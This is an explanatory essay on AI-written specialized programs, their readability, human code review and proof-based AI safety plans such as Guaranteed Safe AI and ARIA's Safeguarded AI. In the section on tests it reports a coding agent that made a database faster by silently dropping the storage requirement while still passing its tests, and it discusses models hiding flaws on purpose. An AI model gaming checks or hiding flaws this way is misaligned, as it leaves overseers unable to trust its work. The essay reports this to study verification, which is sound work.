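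*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a much simpler harness that writes every observation and action to a log file and lets the agent search the file with code. Its prompt is about 30 lines, compared with about 600 for Rodionov's earlier agent. With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG scored 41.2% and Rodionov's agent 45.1%, but PRO-LONG used 5.8 times fewer tokens. With Claude Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG beat the best specialized harness by about three percentage points.

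Agents given the simple harness still wrote specialized code of their own. Fox and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulator of a game, then a script that replayed the log and compared the predicted boards with the real ones, much the same check that Rodionov had imposed. When ARC Prize tested Astra with PRO-LONG, Astra wrote separate programs for finding routes, combat and predicting patrols in a maze game. These programs contain explicit knowledge of a single game, which a general model discovered by playing. Of all the contests, this one best fits the vindication reading.

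### Why scaffolding becomes unnecessary

Engineers sometimes write code to make up for something a model does badly, such as checking its answers. The next model trains by reinforcement learning on tasks where checking leads to more correct answers, so it learns to check without being told. The old code then duplicates the model's work or forces the model to follow a worse procedure than its own.

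Training can't replace everything scaffolding provides. If a model loses its earlier reasoning after every move, making it smarter won't recover that reasoning, and a contest program's score is unknown until somebody submits it. Memory, the ability to run code, and feedback from the real task therefore seem likely to stay useful, while instructions on how to solve the problem tend to become obsolete.

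Cheap labor makes this turnover easier to afford. Suppose a specialist system saves a company $20,000 a month and the next general model makes it obsolete after four months. It is worth building only if it costs less than $80,000, which pays for 800 hours of engineering at $100 an hour, or about 2,900 hours at the Bun port's price of $27.50. But faster progress in general models makes specialist systems obsolete sooner. If the next model arrives after one month, the savings pay for only about 730 hours, even at the lower price.

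### Where code keeps its lead

An AI-written program can stay useful after a general model has matched its results, because it is cheaper and faster to run. AutoHarness's game programs cost almost nothing to run, and HuGo's programs correct a robot's movements faster than the model that wrote them could. Falling computing costs will reduce the cost advantage, and faster models may reduce the speed advantage. While these advantages last, a stronger model is more likely to replace the program with a better one than to do the job itself.

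Code can also do more with little data. PromptPO, for example, needed substantially fewer interactions than reinforcement learning on most of the tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill tried. Someone who knows the law of gravity can predict a planet's path from a few observations, while a neural network without that knowledge would need many more. Needing less data matters most when each trial uses a real machine or patient, because cheaper chips don't lower the cost of those trials.

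A program also applies its rules the same way every time, and a computer can sometimes prove that the program is correct. Neither property helps when the rules are wrong or the situation is new, as MYCIN's advice on cholera showed.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) cites the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton because it is not a general method and has been the strongest program since 2020. Stockfish does show that a specialized system can remain the best for years, but it is a weak counterexample because it now relies on search and a trained network, and the two methods Sutton recommends are search and learning.

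### Weng's next paradigm and its skeptics

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng makes the boldest claim for machine-written rules, calling heuristic learning a candidate for the next paradigm. He describes AI development as moving from pretraining on text to training on human ratings, and then to large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last stage made checkable problems solvable, and he thinks heuristic learning could do the same for any problem an agent can keep working on.

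Weng's main reason is continual learning, the ability to learn new things without losing old ones. When a neural network trains on a new task, the changes to its weights can erase what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A program can keep an old ability as a rule, with a test that fails if a later edit breaks it. Weng admits that code can lose abilities too, but engineers already have tools for finding such faults.

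His own Atari results are a reason for caution. Codex's programs led early, but reinforcement learning overtook them with more play, the pattern Sutton described. A stronger agent might have kept improving, so the result isn't conclusive.

Weng also expects the two approaches to work together. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, he proposes that agents use code to respond quickly to new experience, turn that experience into clean training data, and periodically train the neural network on it. Much of what the rules had captured would then end up in the network's weights. If this works, code would serve partly as temporary storage for a general learning method, which would come much closer to confirming the bitter lesson than to reversing it. Weng leaves open how to keep such narrow data from destabilizing the model.

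Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill connect their results to the bitter lesson more cautiously. They argue that a language model may have a practical advantage because it draws on far more data and knowledge than one researcher could build into an algorithm. They also suspect that the human assumptions in that knowledge could keep PromptPO from greatly exceeding human ability. This is plausible when a model mostly recalls known methods, but AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications shows that a long search with a reliable score can go beyond what people had found.

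Skeptics doubt that any of this counts against Sutton. Brent Buckner, replying to the Econlib essay on the bitter lesson, argues that calling for better learning algorithms does not refute the lesson, and that people may do little to design those algorithms if AI companies automate their research. The same reasoning applies to specialist systems. When a general model writes a system's rules and a later model rewrites them, the improvement no longer comes from human experts.

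## Whether people can understand machine-written programs

The people responsible for a machine-written system may never have worked on its code. Much of the appeal of explicit systems is that these people could still read the code, but they might read every line and still not know what the program will do.

### Reading, predicting and explaining

Understanding a program can mean knowing what each line does, predicting how the whole program will behave, or explaining why its rules work. Legibility is how far a person with limited time can predict and explain what a system will do by reading it, so it requires more than knowing what each line does.

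In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model decomposable if each input, number and calculation in it has an intuitive meaning. He calls it simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculations by hand in a reasonable time. A line such as `x = 0.7 * x + y` is easy to read, but it isn't decomposable if x and y don't stand for anything recognizable.

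Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Each level of a decision tree adds one yes-or-no question, so a tree with 20 levels can have more than a million endpoints, although any single decision takes only 20 answers. An investigator could easily retrace one decision after an accident, but nobody could foresee every decision the tree might make. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore limits the depth of its trees so that a person can simulate them. A tree with four levels has at most 16 endpoints.

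Even a rule whose output is easy to predict can be dangerous if nobody knows why it works. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given these patients less treatment, making the prediction false.

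### A packing rule with eleven branches

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a fixed-size bin while using as few bins as possible. FunSearch, the program search that preceded AlphaEvolve, produced several rules for this problem, and its developers wrote that its programs tend to be interpretable. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested that claim in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* by working out what the rules do.

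One rule, c12, is for bins that hold 150 units and items of 20 to 100 units. It scores each bin by the space that would be left after adding the item, and the bin with the highest score gets the item:

```
if   leftover <= 2:   score = 4
elif leftover <= 3:   score = 3
elif leftover <= 5:   score = 2
elif leftover <= 7:   score = 1
elif leftover <= 9:   score = 0.9
elif leftover <= 12:  score = 0.95
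elif leftover <= 15:  score = 0.97
elif leftover <= 18:  score = 0.98
elif leftover <= 20:  score = 0.98
elif leftover <= 21:  score = 0.98
else:                 score = 0.99
```

The scores from 0.9 to 0.98 have no effect, although they look like finely balanced preferences. An empty bin is always available, and it scores 0.99 because it would have at least 50 units left. A bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left is therefore never chosen. Changing 0.95 to 0.5 would not affect any decision, and five of the eleven branches could be removed.

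Herrmann and Pallez wrote a much shorter rule with the same basic idea:

```
if some bin would have at most 5 units left:
    use the fullest such bin
else:
    use the first bin that would have at least 24 units left
```

Suppose an item of 60 units arrives, and two bins have 75 and 90 units free. Both rules put it in the bin with 90, because the other would have 15 units left and no item is that small. The reason for the rule is that a gap of less than 20 units is wasted for good, so the program should accept only very small gaps and otherwise leave room for another item.

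Knowing the reason also helps a reader predict when the rule will fail. If few items arrive, the space the program left open may never be filled. Herrmann and Pallez found that with fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse than BestFit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. In tests with 500 items, their shorter rule beat c12 by 0.7% on average and BestFit by 2.7%. They chose the two numbers in their rule after trying many pairs on the same kind of problem, which favors the rule slightly, but several other pairs did about as well.

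Another FunSearch rule, c14, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. It starts by computing this score for each bin:

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

Here b is the bin's free space, c is its capacity and s is the item's size. The program then reverses the sign of the score for every bin the item would not fill exactly, and subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Every step is ordinary arithmetic, but the scheduling researchers Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to learn what the rule does. It usually opens a new bin when the best alternative would leave a gap of less than about 20 units, a number that appears nowhere in the code. They concluded that studying c14 had been no different from studying a black box.

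*Beyond the Hype* (2025) found that most packing rules evolved with language models did not work well on distributions of item sizes that differed from their training examples. A reader could have guessed this from the shorter rule, since its numbers depend on the smallest item, but would have had difficulty guessing it from c14.

### Misleading comments and growing programs

Programmers usually rely on names and comments to tell them what code is for. In machine-written code these can be wrong even when the program performs well. Herrmann and Pallez print a third packing rule, from a search system called EoH, in which this line (with clearer names) has a comment about penalizing large bins:

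```
adjust = where(leftover > 3 * item, base + 0.8, base + 0.3)
```

The line adds 0.5 points to a bin's score if the bin would have a lot of space left. The bin with the highest score gets the item, so the line rewards leftover space, and a reviewer who trusted the comment would expect the opposite. Nothing in the search would correct the comment, because comments don't affect a program's score.

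Researchers have found similar problems elsewhere. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites an analysis that found code from OpenAI's early Codex model sometimes contained names that indicated the wrong algorithm. Newer models probably make this mistake less often.

Searches can also make programs longer. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the programs that language models wrote during repeated rounds of improvement on three kinds of problem. The code tended to grow over the search, especially with GPT-4o. More complex programs tended to perform better on general optimization and bin packing, but worse on the traveling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. In one of the traveling salesperson searches, the code grew steadily even though none of the measured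 features was strongly related to performance.

These correlations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-era models, so they don't show that current agents write needlessly long code. They suggest that extra complexity sometimes makes a program better. If so, a buyer who wants a legible program may have to accept a slightly worse one.

### How well people find faults

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chatbot's help. For a third method, they only read the description. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each method, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

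| Code | Faults found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Using the chatbot seems worthwhile here, since it cut the average writing time from about 25 minutes to 15 and added only half a minute to the search. But a person reviewing an agent's program is usually in a situation closer to the third row. Participants who searched unfamiliar code knew it contained faults and had only one method to check, but they still missed a third of the faults.

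Oertel and colleagues did not test whether machine-written code is harder to understand than code by another person. Two of the three unfamiliar methods came from a language model and the third from a public library, and the choice of task made no significant difference. People may understand code better when they have worked on it. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering what they had written, compared with 34% in the chatbot-assisted code.

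How much work people delegate seems to affect how well they understand the code. Oertel and colleagues describe another experiment, in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that when programmers changed an unfamiliar codebase, their code passed more tests with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, than without it (7.2 against 4.2), but they understood the codebase no better. With only 15 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in understanding.

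These results come from small programs and short sessions, and Oertel and colleagues used a fairly weak model. Three participants saw little or no difference on these small tasks but expected a bigger one on larger tasks, which seems likely but is untested.

### Review at a company whose output doubled

A company normally uses its ability to read programs in code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The target was the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

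By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to AI in their preferred model, though some of their other methods gave smaller estimates. The raw increase also includes company-wide trends. The company also had more developers, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

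| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew more than their share did, because the total also grew. If they made up 11% of pull requests before and 32% of a total 3.1 times as large afterward, their number rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment.

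The quality measures did not get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is moderately good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note that these measures miss long-term problems and that the company was an unusually enthusiastic user of AI. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures don't measure understanding directly.

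People could have read all of the code but stopped reading much of it, which is the important finding for the case for explicit systems. AI companies report the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line.

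### Legg's limit on simple predictors

A more fundamental objection is that a very capable program can't be simple, however much an agent tidies it. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a version of this for programs that predict the next bit in a binary sequence.

Legg measures complexity by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it always guesses the next bit correctly. If a predictor p can learn every computable sequence with a complexity of n or less, then:

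K(p) > n − c

Here c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

The proof turns any predictor into a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. If the predictor always guesses 0, for example, the sequence is 1111…, which is very simple. The new program needs only a few more instructions than the predictor, so its sequence can be only slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, this sequence must be more complex than n, so the predictor itself must have a complexity of almost n.

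This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to replace a general model with a program short enough to read in an afternoon. The problem remains even with unlimited data and computing time.

But the theorem is about predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to some complexity, and a specialized system only has to handle its own task. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning.

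A highly complex program can also be well organized. A dictionary with 100,000 entries has high complexity in Legg's sense, yet a reader can look up one word without reading the rest. The theorem leaves open whether a capable AI system could be organized this way. It doesn't favor neural networks either, since their weights count toward their length, and a network that learned everything up to complexity n would have the same minimum length.

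### Comparison with a neural network's internals

As of 2026, researchers can find patterns of activity inside large neural networks that correspond to recognizable concepts, and can sometimes trace how those patterns contribute to an answer. These methods explain parts of some answers but not the whole network. Bodkin and colleagues want AI developers to show that they understand their own work. They would require developers to understand thoroughly how the code behaves, but to understand a model's internals only as well as is normal in the industry. They would not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behavior.

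| System | Meaning of its parts | Prediction by hand | Explanation of why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short packing rule | Clear | Easy | Clear from the sizes of the items |
| c12 | Clear | Easy | Possible after some analysis |
| c14 | Unclear after the first steps | Possible for one item at a time | Mostly from experiments |
| Large neural network | Mostly unknown | Impractical | Partial, for some behaviors |

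Even badly written code has an advantage over a neural network. An engineer can search for every line that uses a variable, change one line and rerun the program, whereas a concept in a network may be spread over many weights. c14 is hard to explain, but it is small enough for an engineer to calculate each of its decisions and for two researchers to find the pattern.

Programs lose some of their advantage over neural networks as they grow. A million lines of tangled code might still be easier to search than a network with a trillion weights, but a reviewer would need experiments to understand either. For a small task, the network can even be easier to understand, as Lipton suggested, because a person could work through ten weights faster than a program with 5,000 special cases.

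### Asking an agent to simplify the code

Agents can also rewrite programs to make them clearer, so cheap labor could reduce the problem it creates. In the flow-control study, agents removed unnecessary parts from their best controllers. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) describes a search that prompts a language model to increase or decrease a particular feature of the code, and one of the features it tracks is total size. A buyer who wants readable code could ask for shorter programs at every step of such a search.

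This reply requires little trust in the agent if the company runs the simplified program. Reviewers can then read and test that program directly, so it doesn't matter whether the agent described the old version accurately. The reply requires far more trust if the company keeps running the complicated program and uses the simple one only as a guide to it.

Herrmann and Pallez made a smoothed version of c12 that used the same number of bins as the original in 68.8% of tests and differed by one bin in the rest. Their plain description of c14 was noticeably less accurate. Such approximations are fine for packing boxes, but in a drug-dosing program even rare disagreements between the two versions could be dangerous.

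### Asking a model to explain the code

Good explanations help people understand machine-written code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes Ivie, a tool that puts short AI-written explanations next to newly generated code. Programmers who used it answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65.0% for those who used a chatbot in their editor. Both groups could consult an AI model, so much of the gain probably came from where and how the explanations appeared.

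Explanations may be most useful to people who know the subject but not the code. *EvoMaestro* (2026) points out that scientists and engineers who use program search can judge ideas in their own field but may need help connecting those ideas to the generated code. A doctor reviewing a machine-written treatment program would be in the same position.

Explanations help people understand code only if they are right, which is doubtful when a model reviews the code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code and accepted faulty code, and that more elaborate prompts could lead them to justify wrong verdicts with persuasive explanations. A model's review can also misdirect an expert's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems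 but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

Reviewers can rely less on trust if they test an explanation as a prediction. The comment in the EoH packing rule implies that bins with a lot of space left will score lower. Anyone could run the line it describes on two bins and see that more space raises the score, even without following the rest of the code. This kind of test works well for behavior that appears in ordinary cases, but much less well for a rule that applies once in 10,000 cases, because the reviewer would have to know which case to try.

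### Reviewing one module at a time

Engineers already handle large programs by dividing them into modules, so nobody needs to understand a whole program at once. Suppose a reviewer can read 300 lines an hour. A million-line program would take about 3,300 hours to review and cost roughly $330,000 at $100 an hour. That is affordable for an important system, although reviewers would have to check the code again whenever an agent rewrote a large part of it.

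Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to check that this kind of divided understanding is real. An independent examiner picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. No single person has to understand everything, but somebody has to understand each important part. If nobody understands a part, development of that part stops until somebody does. They have not reported a trial, so the audits' cost and effect are unknown.

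Dividing the work helps only if the modules are independent, which depends on what Weng calls coupling complexity. In XCON, an engineer could read one rule correctly and still not know when another would override it. Even in c14, a bin's score depends on the bin before it.

Module-by-module review also relies on accurate descriptions. Someone reviewing a module that calls a function named `safe_dose` will usually read the function's description rather than its code. If the description is wrong, every review that relied on it may be wrong too. Reviewers don't have to trust the agent that wrote the description if a person has checked it against the code, or if tests or a proof can replace that check.

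## Building auditable narrow software as a safety strategy

A company that can't review everything its agents write could still review a few programs carefully and let only those programs act in the world. In several AI safety proposals based on this idea, an AI model that nobody fully trusts writes a specialized program, people or other software check it, and users interact only with the finished program.

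### Trusting a program without trusting its author

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (Skalse, 2023) contrasts mathematical proofs with chess moves. A reader who checks every step of a proof doesn't need to trust the mathematician who wrote it, but a weak chess player can't check a grandmaster's suggested move and so has to trust both the grandmaster's skill and desire to help.

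His argument then runs like this:

1. In engineering, business and politics, many of the answers people want from AI are hard to check, like the chess move.
2. To rely on an answer they can't check, people have to trust the neural network that gave it.
3. That trust has to come from understanding the network or from confidence in its training, and both are hard to get.
4. The network could instead write a readable program that produces the answers.
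5. If people can check the program, they can rely on its answers without trusting the network.

The last step works only if the program is much easier to check than its answers, which is sometimes true. A reader can work out every decision of Herrmann and Pallez's short packing rule, but they needed several rounds of experiments to work out the machine-written rule c14. Reading a chess program can show that it only plays chess and doesn't, say, send data over the internet, but not that a particular move is good. The evidence for that comes from the games the program has won.

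### A medical program that never recommends homeopathy

Skalse's example is a language model that gives medical advice. Nobody should be able to talk it into recommending homeopathy. Developers can train the model against this and try many hostile prompts, but they can't try every input, so they can never be very sure. Skalse suggests having the model write an expert system instead, because people might then verify that no input at all leads to homeopathy. A tiny version could look like this:

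```
approved = {"oral fluids", "azithromycin", "see a doctor"}

def advise(patient):
    answer = rules(patient)
    if answer in approved:
        return answer
    return "see a doctor"
```

The medical knowledge is in `rules`, which might be thousands of machine-written lines. The other lines are meant to guarantee that every patient gets one of the three approved answers, but in Python, `rules` could add "homeopathy" to the approved list while it runs. A reviewer would have to read all of `rules` to exclude this, unless the company ran `rules` as a separate program with no access to the list. With that separation, a person can check the guarantee in a minute, however long `rules` is.

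The same wrapper would work if `rules` were a neural network, so this guarantee requires only that answers come from a short list, not that the system be explicit.

Some useful guarantees are about how a program's answers for different patients compare. Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that an extra illness never makes a case look less urgent, as it did in Lipton's pneumonia example. Checking answers one at a time can't catch violations of this rule. But if the program uses only 20 yes-or-no facts, a computer can run all 1,048,576 combinations and compare the results. This comparison doesn't require experts to supply the right answer for each combination.

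A small neural network with the same 20 inputs would be just as easy to test, so much of the benefit comes from keeping the system narrow. Code has an advantage when there are too many possible input values to test them all, as with exact weights, doses and blood values. A proof can follow the program's steps and cover every value at once, which is much harder for a large network.

None of these checks would have saved McCarthy's cholera patient. A real hospital's list of approved drugs would include tetracycline, so a program that recommended only that drug would have passed them.

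### If no readable program exists for a task

Skalse doesn't know whether readable programs could do every job, including a chief executive's. He argues that interpretability has the same limit, because if no readable program can do a task, then a neural network that does it can't be fully interpreted either.

The argument holds if full interpretability means having a description of the network that a person can understand and that determines every answer the network gives. Anyone could follow that description instead of running the network, so it would itself be a readable program for the task.

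The argument is weaker for less complete kinds of understanding. Researchers might learn what each part of a network does and how the parts fit together, but still be unable to replace its weights with readable code, as with the petal detector in Segerie and Gédéon's flower recognizer. Partial understanding can also be useful. A method that reliably showed when a model was giving an answer it had internally marked as false would help even if researchers didn't understand the rest of the network.

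Skalse's claim also leaves open which route is easier. An interpretability researcher starts with a network that already does the task, while a coding agent has to find a method. But the agent can choose any program that works, and the researcher has to explain one particular network. In principle, writing a new program is no harder than explaining the network, since a full explanation would also provide a program. But a readable program could exist and still be too hard for any agent to find.

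### Tests, permissions and proofs

Tests can catch faults that reviewers miss when reading code, and AI can write huge numbers of them. Segerie and Gédéon point to SQLite, a widely used database program that became very reliable without formal proofs and has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. But tests cover only what someone thought to test. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and the new version still passed its tests.

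A company can also limit what a program can do. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, and the Linux verifier blocks unsafe kernel code before it runs. An operating system can deny a program access to files or the network. These limits work even if nobody understands the program. A drug-dosing program with no network connection can't leak patient records, though it can still recommend the wrong dose.

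Formal verification covers more. Somebody writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A proof then shows that the program meets the specification for every input the specification covers, and a computer checks each step. Lorica's example is lean-zip, a version of common compression software written in Lean, which can express programs as well as proofs. Its central property is:

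for every file x: decompress(compress(x)) = x

A one-kilobyte file can have 2⁸¹⁹² different contents, so no set of tests could cover them all.

A small program checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives an extreme case from November 2026. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The organization that develops Lean ran the checker and reported "full confidence" in the result. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its checker in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in every version.

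Skalse's argument works here as he described it, with a machine as the reader. The checker is also harder to fool than a test suite. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, says the checker will be much harder for an AI system to game because the system has to prove correctness for all cases. A proof is especially useful against flaws that a model hides on purpose, since these are harder to find by reading or testing than honest mistakes, but it helps only with the property it proves.

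### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification used to be too expensive for almost all software. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says that verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is nearly six hours per line, or about $5.4 million in total at $100 an hour. At the same rate, verifying the 535,496 lines of Bun would take more than 1,500 person-years. Verifying the CompCert compiler took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

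*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes DARPA's HACMS program, which ran from 2012 to 2017. The program produced verified flight-control software, including software for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers could not break.

AI has considerably cut the labor of writing software and proving it correct. A 2025 benchmark tested whether off-the-shelf language models could write programs from 12,504 specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (used for Rust programs), and 27% in Lean. Early in 2026, Lean's developers used a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs to write lean-zip and prove its central property.

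Later projects were much larger:

- Inc. Russia reports that a university researcher named Sun and her colleagues built an AI tool that verified the protocol of Signal, a private messaging app, in half a day for under $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months, which would cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour. Sun has since joined &Truth, a startup that sells verification.
- Google DeepMind verified Signal's compiled encryption library, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million on whether the machine instructions carry it out. They flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check.
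- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped notice for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the total length, which is about 1.5 million lines per library.

Working on compiled code matters because a compiler can introduce a bug that isn't in the source. The companies all have an interest in impressive results, but the checker makes this less of a problem than usual. DeepMind published its proofs, so outsiders can recheck them. The result for the 123 libraries is weaker than it sounds, because a library can be secure against certain attacks and still give wrong answers.

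In the cost comparison, V was the cost of experts and verification. AI provers replace part of that cost with cheap engineering, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

### Writing the right specification

A compression program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the property that lean-zip proves. A full specification must also require that the output follow the standard format and usually be smaller than the input. Likewise, the useless version of the fast database would have passed verification against a specification that omitted storage.

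Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specifications and the models behind them. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into formal terms. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. The bugs were real, but the exercise didn't show that the kit was correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which would benefit if specifications still needed experts, but others agree. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone must write the specification before an AI system can prove anything, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

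An AI model can draft the specification too, but June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft warn that this can give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. Klein was the first author of the 2009 paper on seL4. The article also quotes Will Wilson, whose company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more faults in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson isn't neutral either, since Antithesis sells testing.

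Specifications are easiest to write for narrow technical tasks like compression and encryption. Nobody knows how to state "this advice is good for the patient" as a formula. The medical expert system MYCIN did not even have an entry for death that a specification could have referred to.

Programs that act in the physical world also need a model of that world. One of HuGo's button-pressing programs worked well in simulation and usually failed on the real robot. A proof that the program worked in the simulator could have been correct and still useless. Segerie and Gédéon criticize proof-based safety plans in general because such plans need a model that is extremely close to reality.

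### From AI services to Guaranteed Safe AI

Proposals to build powerful AI out of narrow parts are older than coding agents. In 2019, the researcher Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task, instead of one agent with its own goals. Some of these services would develop new ones. Segerie and Gédéon, who favor this approach, give the example of a housekeeping robot with one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Drexler's services could be neural networks, so his plan depends more on keeping each service narrow than on making its code readable.

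In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed running powerful AI systems only if they come with a proof that they meet human requirements. They wanted chips that would not run anything without such a proof. They expected AI to do much of the work by writing the proofs and turning what neural networks have learned into code that a computer can verify.

A group that included Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark and Omohundro combined several such plans in 2024 under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. In their approach, a world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

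A heating controller shows how this can cover a learned system. Let d be the difference between a room's temperature and the target. Suppose the world model and the controller, which might be a neural network, together give:

dₜ₊₁ = 0.8dₜ

If L = d², each step multiplies L by 0.64, so L keeps shrinking and the room approaches the target from any starting temperature. Engineers call L a Lyapunov function. Such a function is hard to find for a complicated system but much easier to check, so an untrusted AI can do the search. The guarantee holds only while the world model is right. If someone opens a window, 0.8 may no longer be correct.

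### Safeguarded AI after its change of plan

The best-funded of these proposals is Safeguarded AI, which ARIA backs with £59 million. Its original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only after a "gatekeeper" has verified it.

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 revision of the program's thesis, explains why that plan changed. Frontier AI improved faster than expected, so ARIA canceled the phase that would have trained specialized models and moved £18 million into tools for modeling and proof. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, and according to the thesis, events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and turned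 to cybersecurity.

It now funds eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call for proposals, teams spend the first six weeks of each eight-week cycle building and verifying a component. An independent team then attacks it for a week, and the builders use the last week to review the results and pick a new target. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in specifications, which a proof checker can't detect. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, so they have had little time to produce results.

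The program's aim has changed more than its methods. It was originally meant to control how the most powerful AI reached users, but is now meant to help other software withstand attacks by AI that is already available.

Other groups want to replace critical software. DARPA started its TRACTOR program in 2024 to translate old C code into Rust automatically, which removes many memory errors but doesn't prove what the code does. Inc. Russia reports that investors have put $70 million into &Truth and $295 million into Harmonic, which also builds AI for proofs.

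### Readable code without proofs

Segerie and Gédéon call their proposal "AI safety via pull request". A powerful model stays inside a laboratory and builds another AI system there, one code change at a time. Other models review each change and run automatic tests, and people also review the code. The new system practices in simulation, and reviewers remove dangerous skills before release. Only the audited version leaves the laboratory, and it doesn't keep learning afterward.

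The possible targets for this approach range from a program that screens job applications without using protected characteristics to a readable version of a future GPT model. The proposal is for something in between, such as a household robot that can't learn and has only the skills it needs for chores. Such a robot would probably be safer than one that follows any instruction, but reading its code still wouldn't reveal when its vision network might fail to detect a child.

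One argument from 2024 was that legible code should be orders of magnitude easier to produce than code that is proven correct. This may no longer be true for compression or encryption, because agents now write the proofs and a person may need less time to check a short specification than to read the program. The 2024 claim still seems right for a household robot, since nobody can write the full specification.

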